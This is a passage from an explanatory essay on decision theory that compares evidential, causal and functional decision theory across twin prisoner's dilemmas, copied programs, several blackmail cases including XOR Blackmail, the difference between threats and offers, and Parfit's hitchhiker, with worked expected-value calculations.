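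1. She can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. She may also get a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she gets it.
3. She gets the million if and only if Beth leaves her own thousand.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two features, but its third is that the agent gets the million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave the thousand.

Lewis removes this difference in stages. The prediction needn't come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even needs to make a prediction, because the payout could depend on any process whose result would be a good basis for predicting the choice. One such process is to put a replica of the agent in the same predicament and see what it does. The most readily available replica, though often a poor one, is another person in that predicament, as Beth is for Anna. A prisoner's dilemma is therefore two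 Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

Even a poor replica can be enough for EDT and CDT to give different recommendations. Lewis averages the agent's credence in a match if she takes the thousand and her credence in a match if she leaves it. He finds that the recommendations differ once this average exceeds 0.5005. Below that, both theories recommend defecting, and Lewis would still call the case a version of Newcomb's problem, though not a puzzling one.

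Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, holds that only some prisoner's dilemmas consist of two Newcomb problems, and that only some Newcomb problems are prisoner's dilemmas. For a Newcomb problem to be a prisoner's dilemma, the predictor and the agent must both prefer correctly predicted one-boxing to correctly predicted two-boxing, even though neither could gain by departing alone from the second outcome. In the usual story, the predictor has no such preferences. This does not affect the twins' case, since each twin clearly faces a choice with Lewis's three features.

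The argument shows that anyone who takes one box because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner. It doesn't favour taking one box over taking both, or cooperating over defecting. Lewis would take both boxes, and he would defect no matter how similar the prisoners were or how certain they were that they would decide alike.

The twin case restricts the reasons a two-boxer can give. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can argue that the past is fixed and the million is already in the box or not. In the twin case, Beth might choose at the same moment as Anna or a week later. If she chooses later, a rule that holds only the past fixed would let her act vary. Lewis has to hold it fixed because Anna's act doesn't influence it.

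The dilemma also has no predictor whom causalists could accuse of rewarding irrational people. They can instead argue that cooperators do well because they have cooperative partners. If Beth cooperates, Anna will be rich whatever she does, and she would get another $1,000 by defecting.

### Software twins

Human twins always differ somewhat, so the case against defecting is clearest for computer programs. Suppose someone copies a deterministic program, moves the copy light-years away and gives both programs the same inputs. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. The argument for cooperating goes as follows:

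1. Two deterministic programs with the same code, starting state and inputs do the same thing at every step, unless one malfunctions.
2. So either both will cooperate or both will defect.
3. Each program really chooses, although its code and inputs determine what it will do.
4. In choosing an act, a program also settles whatever is bound to accompany that act. So each settles whether both get a million or both get a thousand.
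5. A program should compare its acts by what it would actually receive if it performed them.
6. So each should cooperate, and CDT is wrong to recommend defecting.

The description of the case guarantees the first two steps, and the third is a general claim about choice in a deterministic world. The dispute is over the fourth. Its appeal is easier to see if each program has a whiteboard. To get certain words onto its twin's distant board, a program only has to write them on its own. It could not win a prize for making the boards differ, because its twin would do the same thing at the same moment. Tossing a coin would help only if the twin's coin landed differently, and then the programs would no longer have the same inputs.

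Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, gives an earlier argument of this kind. He imagines a deterministic universe with two symmetrical halves, in which he has a double who does whatever he does. If he kills a bird with a stone, a second bird dies in the other half. He doesn't throw the second stone himself, so he doesn't cause the second death, but he can ensure it by throwing the first. He calls this "quasi-causation" and says it is more than evidence. Throwing a stone would make him confident that his double had thrown one, but it is also true that if he threw a stone, his double would too.

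Leslie uses an actor to attack the claim that defecting is better whatever the other prisoner does. Suppose the other prisoner is an actor who watches you and tries to press the button you press. Defecting still pays more in each column of the payoff table, but it would be foolish to defect for that reason, because your choice of row largely determines the column. Leslie thinks the same mistake occurs when the other prisoner is a replica. A causalist can agree about the actor and still defect against the replica. She compares rows within a column only if her act doesn't influence which column she is in, and she thinks it influences the actor's choice but not the replica's. So the example shows that the table alone doesn't justify defecting, but it doesn't show that quasi-causation should count as influence.

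### Whether control requires causation

Causalists mainly reply that control requires causation, and neither program has a causal effect on the other. Leslie accepts that quasi-causation runs in both directions, so that each double controls the other. A causalist may think this shows that neither controls the other, and that what they both do follows from how the universe began.

She can also accept Leslie's counterfactual if it backtracks to a different starting state for both programs, and reject it if it involves a malfunction in one of them.

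A defender of the argument will answer that the case excludes malfunctions, so a mismatch is impossible. But if the programs are going to defect, their code and inputs make mutual cooperation impossible too. So impossibility alone can't justify ignoring a mismatch, or the programs would have to ignore mutual cooperation as well.

Before a program finishes deliberating, it doesn't know whether both programs will cooperate or both will defect, but it does know that they will do the same thing. For someone who already accepts EDT, this is a good reason to consider only the matching outcomes, and FDT provides another. But a causalist rejects both theories, and the example adds no premise that she has to accept.

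Suppose a program is 99 per cent sure that its twin will defect. Under CDT, cooperating is then worth $10,000 and defecting $11,000. Yet the program knows that it would receive a million if it turned out to have cooperated. The causalist can say, as she did about the bookmaker's ticket, that the $10,000 measures what cooperating would bring about, not what cooperators should expect to receive. That answer is consistent, but it is harder to believe here than in Newcomb's problem, because no choice the program could make would reveal a difference between it and its twin.

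Under CDT, it also matters when the copying happens. If a program can bind itself to cooperate before it is copied, it should do so, because the copy will inherit the promise, which will then affect what the copy does. An hour after the copying, the same program should defect if it has made no promise, even though the two programs are just as alike as they would have been with the promise. The arguments for cooperating under EDT and FDT apply equally well before and after the copying. Schwarz thinks the intuition behind FDT is that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. A causalist can accept that cooperating with copies is a good pattern, and recommend acquiring it before being copied, without accepting that each act in the pattern is rational.

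### Not knowing which twin one is

Some causalists hope to avoid the problem by appealing to an agent's uncertainty about who she is. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might simulate the agent, who then thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she cares only about the real agent's money and is 99 per cent sure that she will take one box in either role. Under CDT, one-boxing is then worth $995,005 and two-boxing $495,505, so she takes one box.

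To get the same result for twins, we have to change their goals. Suppose that each program assigns equal probability to being program A and program B, and that both aim to maximize A's expected payoff. Cooperating gives A $1,000,000 if the program choosing is B, and defecting gives A $1,000 if it is A. Cooperating therefore adds $500,000 to A's expected payoff and defecting adds $500, so both programs cooperate under CDT.

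But the programs in the dilemma each want money for themselves. Whichever program it is, it gets $1,000 more by defecting, given what the other does, so its uncertainty about which one it is makes no difference. The proposal also fails in Newcomb's problem if the simulation cares only about itself and gets no money. Saying that a program ought to care about its twin would be criticizing its desires, and decision theory is supposed to advise agents with any desires.

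The argument for cooperating does not depend on this uncertainty either. Suppose one program has a blue hat and the other a red one, and each knows which it has. If the colour plays no part in their reasoning, they will still act alike, and cooperating seems as sensible as before.

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* mentions a more radical view, on which a perfect physical copy of you is you. You would then act in both places at once and could cooperate even under CDT. The essay gives this view little weight because the slightest difference, such as differently coloured rooms, would make the copies two agents and end their cooperation.

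### Less exact twins

Leslie thinks imperfect replicas should affect our choices in the same way as perfect ones, but less strongly. He imagines a computer that matches him only 92 per cent of the time, and says it makes no significant difference whether the errors come from an irregular power supply or from a crude model of him. That is right under EDT, where cooperating is worth $920,000 and defecting $81,000 in both cases.

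Under FDT it may matter a great deal. The computer with the bad power supply runs his procedure except when a fault interferes, so s is 0.84 by the formula above. The crude model may use a different method that happens to agree with his 92 per cent of the time. If it does, s could be zero, in which case he should defect.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two agents with similar but not identical decision functions, whose decisions are 80 per cent correlated. If an FDT agent sets her own output to "cooperate", the paper assigns a probability of 0.8 to her opponent cooperating. This assumes that the correlation comes entirely from the similarity of their functions, and that this similarity works like partly sharing a function. But the same correlation could also come from an outside influence, such as the weather. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges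 that a full statement of FDT needs an account of similarity between algorithms, and leaves it for later work.

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that two followers of FDT would often fail to cooperate. No real agent has the time and memory to carry out an ideal decision procedure exactly, and two agents will probably take different shortcuts:

```
ideal procedure → Anna's approximation → Anna's act
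ideal procedure → Beth's approximation → Beth's act
```

If Anna sets the output of her approximation, the output of Beth's stays the same, so Anna defects. If she instead conditions on her approximation's output, it is evidence about the output of Beth's, and she cooperates if the two approximations are similar enough. The essay therefore argues for an evidential version of the theory, though it notes that poor approximations of that version might not cooperate either.

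One reply is that Anna and Beth may happen to use the same approximation. According to the essay, this is too unlikely to help, since there are so many ways to approximate a theory. With a million dollars at stake, however, a chance of slightly more than one in a thousand is enough. The objection is more serious when M is only $2,000, because the chance must then exceed one half.

The essay also considers letting Anna reason as if she were setting the output of the ideal procedure, since both she and Beth are trying to follow it. Beth's act would then be downstream of what Anna sets. But it isn't clear that Anna can set this output, because her approximation of the ideal procedure doesn't determine what the procedure returns. If she only pretends that she can, she needs some other reason not to defect.

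Twins can have different code and different inputs and still make the same decision. A comment on *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* describes one twin in a red room and the other in a blue room, running programs in two languages that differ only in swapping the meanings of capital and small letters. If one twin's reasoning leads it to cooperate, swapping the colours and the letters throughout that reasoning gives the reasoning that leads the other twin to cooperate.

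Other differences look just as slight but may matter more. Suppose Anna sees a light in her room that means Beth has already chosen, and Beth saw no such light. Anna couldn't influence Beth's choice with or without the light, but seeing it may make her think that it is too late to make a difference, a thought Beth never had. Learning the order of events can therefore make the twins less likely to choose alike and give Anna a reason to defect even under EDT.

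### Unequal positions

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes twins whose roles differ. Someone copies a deterministic agent and randomly makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns its own role but can't communicate with the other. In each pair of payoffs, the inmate's comes first:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
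| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The guard and the inmate have observed different things, so FDT treats them as setting different outputs, one for "I am the guard" and one for "I am the inmate". A procedure could return "cooperate" for one and "defect" for the other without contradiction, so neither output depends on the other. If each copy sets only its own output, both defect, and they get −1 and 0 instead of the 3 and 4 they would get if both cooperated.

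The two outputs may both depend on some deeper computation, but this doesn't help, because the guard cuts the arrow from that computation when it sets its own output. In the same way, a CDT agent who sets her act cuts the arrow from the origin she shares with her twin. FDT intervenes further back, so that the twin's act is downstream of the intervention, but the same problem recurs for anything that shares a cause with the variable FDT sets.

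Under EDT, the copies can still cooperate after learning their roles if one's act is good enough evidence about the other's. With these payoffs, each should cooperate if the probability that their acts match is more than 5/7, or about 0.71.

The essay's remedy is to intervene further back again and choose one policy for both roles. If a copy is equally likely to be the guard or the inmate, the four policies have these expected payoffs:

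| Policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 3.5 |
| Cooperate only as the guard | 0.5 |
| Cooperate only as the inmate | 0.5 |
| Defect in both roles | −0.5 |

The copies should therefore cooperate in both roles. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* makes the same proposal and compares it to the work of John Rawls and John Harsanyi, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* concedes that its objection may not apply to the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, in which an agent already chooses among policies.

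In the guard's case, each copy gains from the policy even after learning its role, because the other follows it too. In other cases, one twin has to lose for the other to gain. Suppose a coin picks either Anna or Beth, and the one it picks can pay $1,000 to give the other $1,000,000. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500 for each twin. Once Anna knows that the coin has picked her, paying only costs her $1,000. Beth has no decision to make, so Anna's choice can't be evidence about what Beth will choose. Under CDT and EDT, Anna keeps her money, and she does the same under FDT if she sets only the output for the role she is in. If she follows the best policy for both roles, she pays the $1,000, though she would have received the $1,000,000 only if the coin had picked Beth.

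## Blackmail by someone who predicts the reply

Ruth's policy towards blackmail may influence whether anyone blackmails her, whereas Anna's policy in the coin case has no influence on which twin the coin toss selects. Ruth's blackmailer wrote because he expected her to pay. His letter therefore depends on a prediction of her reply, even though the letter comes before the reply and is one of its causes.

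Yudkowsky and Soares describe a strict version of this situation, which they call Mechanical Blackmail. The blackmailer has information that incriminates both him and his victim, Ruth, and publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. He has written a program that will publish it unless Ruth sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. If he starts the program, it sends Ruth a letter explaining the threat, and he can no longer stop it. He predicts perfectly how she would respond to the letter, and he starts the program if and only if he predicts that she would pay. Because the program runs by itself, Ruth can't hope that he will lose his nerve.

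In Schwarz's own version, the victim brings about the harm. A man has committed an indiscretion, and a woman who has found out considers asking him for hush money. He could refuse and expose her as a blackmailer, but that would also reveal his indiscretion, which would hurt him more than paying. She will ask if she knows that he will then do whatever is best for him, but not if she knows that he would expose her anyway. Schwarz says decision theorists usually treat this as a case in which the man would be better off if he were irrational.

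### Two ways of supposing a refusal

Let F be what Ruth's decision procedure returns for the situation in which she has received the letter. In Mechanical Blackmail, the prediction and the reply both depend on it:

```
F → prediction → letter → Ruth's reply → loss
F → Ruth's reply
```

Under CDT, Ruth intervenes on her reply. This doesn't change the letter, which is causally upstream of the reply, and the program is already running. Paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her $1,000,000, so she pays. She also pays under EDT, because she has read the letter and takes it as given.

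Under FDT, Ruth sets F. If F is "pay", the blackmailer predicts this, starts the program and gets his $1,000. If F is "refuse", he predicts that and doesn't start it, so she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

When Ruth sets F to "refuse", she imagines a world in which no letter comes, so she doesn't refuse anything. Schwarz objects that this can't be what "if I refused" means in English, where "if I refused, I would refuse" is trivially true. He suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares stop describing their theory in terms of what would happen if the agent performed an act. Their graph for this case already fits his suggestion. It has one output for when a letter comes and another for when none does, and the blackmailer's decision determines which output controls what Ruth does.

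### When the prediction can be wrong

A perfect predictor never threatens anyone who would refuse. If he makes mistakes, some refusers will receive letters, and refusing will cost them a great deal. Suppose he threatens people who would refuse with probability r, and people who would pay with probability q. Then

```
average loss of a refuser = r × damage
average loss of a payer   = q × payment
```

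Refusing is the better policy only if r × damage is less than q × payment. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which the blackmailer threatens every payer and 0.09 per cent of refusers. Each payer loses $1,000. Nine in 10,000 refusers lose $1,000,000 each, which averages $900 per refuser, so under FDT Ruth refuses. They add that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011 per cent. They seem to have meant 0.11 per cent, since at 0.011 per cent refusers would lose only $110 on average.

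As a worked example with a less accurate blackmailer, let r be 0.01 and q be 0.99:

```
refuse: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000
pay:    0.99 × 1,000     =    990
```

Ruth should now pay even under FDT. An FDT agent therefore sometimes gives in to blackmail, even when the blackmailer predicts her reply with 99 per cent accuracy.

The same accuracy is more than enough to justify one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing costs the agent only $1,000 when the predictor has taken no account of her. Refusing a threat that would have come anyway costs Ruth $999,000 more than paying. To compare the two cases, suppose that the blackmailer works through Ruth's decision procedure with probability s, and otherwise tosses a fair coin to decide whether to threaten her. Ruth should then refuse only if s is more than about 0.998, whereas in Newcomb's problem FDT recommends one-boxing even when s is just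 over 0.001.

Ruth can use r and q this way only if they are also the chances of a threat when she supposes that her procedure gives a different output. If the blackmailer chose her because she is rich and rich people usually pay, he is like the predictor who looks only at nationality, and under FDT she should pay.

The blackmailer's errors can harm him too, because he also suffers from publication. He gains $1,000 when he threatens a payer and loses $1,000,000 when he threatens a refuser. If half the people he considers would refuse, he profits on average only if r × 1,000,000 is less than q × 1,000, which is also the condition for refusing to be the better policy. With the numbers in the worked example, he profits only if more than about 91 per cent of the people he considers would pay, so a self-interested blackmailer with that error rate would operate only where refusers are rare.

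The size of the demand matters as much as the blackmailer's accuracy. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) describes an earlier version in which the victim is a program that trades on the stock market. A researcher who has the program's source code threatens to release a virus that will cost the program and himself at least $150 million each unless it pays him $100 million. If the damage is exactly $150 million, refusing is the better policy whenever r is less than two thirds of q. For example, a researcher who threatened 60 per cent of refusers and 95 per cent of payers would be a poor predictor, but refusers would still lose less on average ($90 million) than payers ($95 million).

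### Refusing a threat already made

Schwarz thinks FDT's advice is absurd once the threat has arrived. He imagines that you have a secret that would ruin you, and that you can keep it by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer's predictions are extremely reliable but not infallible, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz says you should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz asks how that is relevant: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

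Schwarz's example requires a remarkably good predictor. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if r is less than a millionth of q. One reader of his post objected that an FDT agent would pay a fallible blackmailer who asked for little enough. Schwarz replied that a blackmailer could be fallible but still reliable enough that such an agent would refuse to pay. Both are right, and Schwarz needs only one such case, in which an agent accepts ruin to save a dollar.

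Defenders of FDT reply that refusing prevents threats. They mean that blackmailers leave people alone if they can predict that those people would refuse, not that refusing discourages future blackmailers, since Schwarz has excluded any future ones. The loss that Schwarz describes occurs only if the blackmailer is fallible, because an infallible one never sends a refuser a letter. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this loss. Their agent refuses even when she knows that the blackmailer has predicted wrongly, and in that case her refusal has prevented nothing. The reply therefore gives a good reason for wanting to be a refuser, but Schwarz already agrees that refusers can have an advantage. It doesn't establish the further claim that someone who has been threatened should refuse.

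The two sides also measure success differently. Schwarz prefers to compare agents who face the same decision, however they came to face it. Among people who have received a threat, those who pay do much better. Yudkowsky and Soares compare everyone who might have received one, and in that group refusers do better if the blackmailer predicts accurately enough. The theories themselves differ on whether to hold the threat fixed, as Schwarz's comparison does, or let it vary. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

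Schwarz also argues that the second comparison doesn't always favour FDT, since somebody might punish people for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair because the punishment depends on the theory a person follows, not on what she would do. But a causalist can complain that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, since the agent's winnings depend partly on what is already in the opaque box, which she can't control. Schwarz doubts that any independent definition of fairness would make FDT always do better.

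Another way to avoid threats is to have different desires. If Ruth were so proud that she would rather be ruined than give in, she would refuse under CDT, and a blackmailer who knew this would leave her alone. Schwarz would design an agent this way, keeping CDT but changing what the agent cares about. One of his readers objects that this confuses goals with strategies. Schwarz's proposal shows that a person can resist blackmail without following FDT, so the benefits of resisting aren't enough to establish FDT. But the proposal doesn't help Ruth if she wants only to keep her money and her secret.

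Some defenders of refusing suggest that the person reading the letter may exist only in the predictor's forecast, as some causalists suggest about Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein say that a refusing agent acts, in a sense, as if it couldn't tell whether it existed only in the forecast. Schwarz answered a reader's similar suggestion by saying he is sure that he is real.

Under CDT, doubts about whether she is real give Ruth a reason to refuse only if she already expects to refuse. Suppose the blackmailer makes his perfect prediction by running a conscious simulation of her, and that she cares only about the real Ruth's money. If she expects to pay whether she is simulated or real, she is equally likely to be either. Refusing would save the real Ruth $1,000 if she is the simulation and cost her $999,000 if she is real, so she pays. If she expects to refuse in both cases, she concludes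 that she is the simulation, because only the simulation would ever see a letter. She then refuses so that the real Ruth won't get one.

### Promising to refuse

A causalist can agree that Ruth should bind herself to refuse before the blackmailer predicts her reply, just as an agent in Newcomb's problem should promise to take one box if she can do so early enough. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly and Ruth would otherwise pay, her commitment is worth up to $1,000 to her. Soares and Fallenstein point out that someone who uses CDT to design an agent will design one that refuses, although under CDT an agent that has already received the threat should pay.

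The Retro Blackmail case is meant to show that binding oneself in advance isn't always enough. The researcher obtains the trading program's original code before the program gets a chance to alter itself so that it can never pay. He uses that code to predict whether the program will alter itself and whether it will pay, and releases the virus only if he is confident that it will pay.

Under CDT, the program reasons that altering itself now can't affect what the researcher infers from its old code. If he predicts the alteration, he won't release the virus, and the program gains nothing by altering itself. If he predicts no alteration, he will release the virus, and a program that can't pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. So the program doesn't alter itself, the researcher foresees this, and the program loses $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay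 $49 million to stop someone else from altering it. If the program instead supposes that a different choice would change the output everywhere its decision procedure runs, the researcher's prediction varies with its choice, and it alters itself.

The case also separates two reasons for refusing ordinary blackmail. An updateless CDT agent, which sets aside what it has observed, refuses if its policy influences the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it would still pay in Retro Blackmail, because the researcher bases his prediction on an earlier copy of the agent. To refuse, the agent must set aside the letter and also treat its present choice as settling what the earlier copy would have done. A causalist will reject this for the reason she gave about twins, since the program can't now influence a copy made earlier.

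### A letter about termites

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a case called XOR Blackmail, where "XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both". Ruth has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest man who predicts perfectly finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes her a letter asking for $1,000, and he sends it if and only if exactly one of the following holds:

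- The house has termites.
- Ruth would pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule. It can't affect the termites, and neither can Ruth's reply. In an exchange that MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, published about the theory, Soares lists four possible worlds: letter and termites, letter and no termites, no letter and termites, and no letter and no termites. Ruth's policy leaves only two of them consistent with the man's rule:

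| Ruth's policy | If there are termites | If there are no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

If the chance of termites is 1 per cent, the average losses are

```
pay:    0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 10,990
refuse: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0     = 10,000
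```

A policy of paying affects when the letter comes but doesn't protect the house. The difference in average cost between paying and refusing is much larger in Soares and Fallenstein's original version. There, a trading program has a 0.4 per cent chance of losing $150 million in a company scandal, and the letter asks for $100 million. A policy of paying costs $100.2 million on average, and a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million.

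Under EDT, Ruth pays. Because she has the letter, she can be certain that there are no termites if she pays and that there are termites if she refuses, so she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000. The tickle defence doesn't change this, because she would reason the same way even if she knew her own motives perfectly. But if she could commit to a policy before any letter came, she would commit to refusing, even under EDT, because her policy is no evidence about termites until she learns whether the letter has come.

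Under CDT, she refuses because the termites come before her reply in the causal order. The man's decision to write depended partly on them, and his letter prompts her reply. She therefore holds her credence in termites fixed when she compares paying with refusing, and paying leaves her $1,000 worse off whatever that credence is.

Under FDT, she refuses. Whether the letter comes depends on her decision procedure, but whether she has termites does not. She therefore lets the letter vary and compares an expected loss of $10,990 if her policy is to pay with $10,000 if it is to refuse. *Cheating Death in Damascus* subtracts the $1,000 even when no letter comes, which raises the first figure to $11,000, but refusing is still better.

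Suppose Ruth refuses, finds termites and wonders what would have happened if she had paid. In CDT's counterfactual, she still has the letter and the termites, she is $1,000 poorer, and the man has predicted wrongly. In FDT's counterfactual, he foresees the payment and sends no letter, but the house still has termites.

The man's rule connects Ruth's reply to the letter, the termites and the accuracy of his prediction. If she supposes a different reply, at least one of these has to change, and each theory changes a different one:

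| | Fixed when Ruth supposes another reply | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | The letter and the accuracy of the prediction | The termites |
| CDT | The letter and the termites | The accuracy of the prediction |
| FDT | The termites and the accuracy of the prediction | The letter |

The letter and the termites both come before Ruth's reply in the causal order, so CDT holds both fixed. FDT treats them differently because only the letter depends on a prediction of what Ruth's procedure returns. It bases the distinction on that dependence rather than on causal order.

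The correspondent in MIRI's exchange suggests that refusing is the best strategy at the outset, but that paying is best once the letter has arrived. Soares replies that paying doesn't affect whether there are termites, so it wastes $1,000 whatever Ruth has learned. A causalist can accept that answer as it stands. But Soares also lets the letter's arrival depend on how Ruth would respond. He says the man has to consider what Ruth would do in a world with a letter and no termites to find out whether that world is possible. If she would refuse there, it isn't possible, and he won't write to her unless she has termites.

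An evidentialist can defend paying by noting that, among people who receive letters, every payer has a sound house and every refuser has termites. This is awkward for the causalist, because payers also did better among letter recipients in Mechanical Blackmail, and Schwarz counted that in CDT's favour. She can answer that two people with the same letter don't face the same decision if only one of them has termites. But then she is comparing people who are alike in every fact that their replies don't affect, which is CDT's own rule. Averaging over everyone, with or without a letter, favours refusing in both cases if the predictor is accurate enough, but the causalist has already rejected such averages in Newcomb's problem.

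A fallible predictor makes less difference here than in Mechanical Blackmail. Suppose the man predicts Ruth's reply correctly 99 per cent of the time, whether she pays or refuses. Given the letter, her credence in termites is about 0.0001 if she pays and 0.5 if she refuses, so under EDT she still pays. Soares says that even 51 per cent accuracy can be enough if termites cost enough compared with the payment. With the figures used here, 51 per cent is slightly too low, because paying would lower her expected loss from termites by only about $792, which is less than the payment. At 52 per cent the reduction is about $1,586, and she pays.

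Under FDT, refusing the termite letter is the better policy even if the man is only guessing, because refusing never costs Ruth anything. Refusing the other blackmailer can cost her $1,000,000, so it is better only if he seldom threatens people who refuse.

### Threats and offers

Ruth can ignore the termite letter and be no worse off than if nobody had written, so the letter is not really blackmail. In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing does leave her worse off than if the blackmailer had done nothing. This suggests identifying blackmail by comparing the victim's outcome with a default. But people also lose something when they decline an ordinary trade, so the default has to distinguish losing a benefit from suffering a harm.

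*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* asks whether blackmail is a basic concept in decision theory or a class of situations that provoke a useful human reaction, as rudeness does. To use "don't respond to blackmail" as a decision rule, one must already be able to tell blackmail from trade.

A legal default doesn't always give the answer Ruth needs, because a blackmailer's right to publish her secret doesn't tell her whether he would. Econlib quotes an argument by Block and Gordon that blackmail violates nobody's rights, because the blackmailer is free to publish and so may sell his silence. If a reporter was about to print Ruth's secret and offers to drop the story for $1,000, paying improves her position. But if the program's author would have kept quiet for his own protection, a policy of paying gives him a reason to start the program. Ruth might have the same secret and face the same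 price in both cases, and both people might be within their rights.

*semi open thread blackmail* gives an example in which a contract leaves the default open. A maker agrees to build a car for £100, and the contract doesn't mention the colour. Black paint costs him £1 and green paint costs £150. The buyer much prefers black but saw no need to say so. The maker then asks for another £50 not to paint the car green. If he had known that the buyer would never pay extra, he would have used black anyway to save money, so his demand is a threat compared with what he would have done. One could also describe it as an offer to provide black, because the contract allows green.

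*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* tentatively suggests defining the default as the course of action that uses up the least of one's resources. That gives the right result for the car, since green costs the maker more. It works less well for a ferryman who has taken his passengers' money, stops rowing halfway across the river and demands more. Sitting still takes less effort than rowing, so it would be the default, and his demand would count as an offer to row them ashore, though most passengers would call it a threat.

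Another test is whether it is better to be known as someone who would pay or as someone who would refuse. In a trade it is better to be known as willing to pay, since otherwise the seller won't bring the goods, while under a threat it is better to be known as unwilling. By this test, the reporter's proposal is a trade and the maker's demand is a threat. The test also explains why the ferryman is hard to classify, since the answer depends on whether he would row on if he knew that nobody would pay. But to apply the test, Ruth has to know what the other person would do to someone who refuses and to someone who pays. If she knows that, she can calculate the average losses directly, without deciding whether to call the proposal blackmail.

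Under CDT, the default in which nobody makes a demand is irrelevant to a person who has already received one, because she can no longer cause that default. Under FDT, she can still suppose that nobody made the demand, provided it depended on a prediction of her answer.

A blackmailer can try to break that dependence by threatening everyone, without considering who would pay. Then r and q are equal, and Ruth pays under both FDT and CDT. In Mechanical Blackmail, he would profit from this policy only if more than 99.9 per cent of people paid. If he adopted it because he foresaw that people who reason like Ruth give in to blackmailers who ignore predictions, she could have prevented the threat by being someone who refuses those blackmailers too, but not if he adopted it out of stubbornness. So even when he made no prediction about her before writing, Ruth may have to ask why he decided to ignore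 such predictions.

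## Facts known before the choice

The blackmail letter is a cause of Ruth's reply, and she has also read it. Causing a choice and being known to the person choosing usually occur together, because people mostly learn about a fact through its effects on them. Testing which of the two affects a theory's recommendation requires varying one while holding the other fixed.

Suppose the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, when full, gives off a faint scent that makes people less greedy without their noticing. The contents now influence the agent's choice, but she still doesn't know what they are. Under EDT she takes one box, because doing so is still good evidence that the box is full. Now suppose instead that there is no scent and the box stays closed, but she finds and reads the predictor's written forecast. The forecast influences both the contents and her choice, but the contents don't influence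 her choice. She still knows what is in the box, so under EDT she takes both boxes.

| Position of the fact | She knows it | She doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream of her act | The letter Ruth is answering | The contents of the scented box |
| Neither upstream nor downstream | The contents of the closed box, once she has read the forecast | The contents of the box in the ordinary problem |
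| Downstream of her act | An outcome that a reliable oracle has reported | Whether she will pass if she studies |

EDT's advice depends on the column, because an agent who is certain of a fact remains certain of it whichever act she supposes. CDT's advice depends on the row, because only facts downstream of the act may vary with it. FDT's advice depends on whether the fact depends on her decision procedure, which the table doesn't record.

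### Transparent boxes and the hitchhiker

If an agent sees $1,000,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, she can have $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,001,000 by taking both. If she sees an empty box, she can have nothing or $1,000. Under EDT she now takes both boxes in either case, as she does under CDT. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that followers of both theories tend to end up poor here, although evidentialists like to ask causalists why they aren't rich. An accurate predictor foresees that followers of either theory would take both boxes, and so leaves one box empty.

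Under FDT, an agent who sees the million takes one box. The predictor put the million in that box because she expected the agent's procedure to return "one box" when he saw it full. If the agent supposes that his procedure returns "two boxes" instead, he also supposes that the box is probably empty, even though he can see the money in it.

A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert. He will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 once she is there. He judges people well, and he has no way to make her pay. When she reaches the city, she knows he has rescued her. She keeps her money under both CDT and EDT, since paying can no longer help her. She pays under FDT, because the rescue depended on his prediction of what her decision procedure would output.

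EDT agrees with CDT here because she knows the driver's rescue decision, not because the decision lies in the past. Suppose instead that the driver decides based on whether he expects her to sign over the $1,000, then asks her to sign before he announces his decision. The decision is still in the past when she chooses, but she doesn't know what it is. Under EDT she signs, because signing is evidence that he will take her, while under CDT she doesn't sign.

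### Choosing a policy before looking

FDT's treatment of these cases is easiest to follow if the agent chooses a whole policy, using the credences she had before she observed anything:

1. List the observations she might make.
2. List the policies, each of which assigns an act to every observation.
3. For each policy, work out how likely each observation would be if that were her policy, and how well she would then do.
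4. Add up the results, weighted by those probabilities, and pick the policy with the highest total.
5. Make the observation and do what the policy assigns to it.

In symbols, with π for a policy and o for an observation,

```
U(π) = Σ_o P(o if π) × V(o, π)
```

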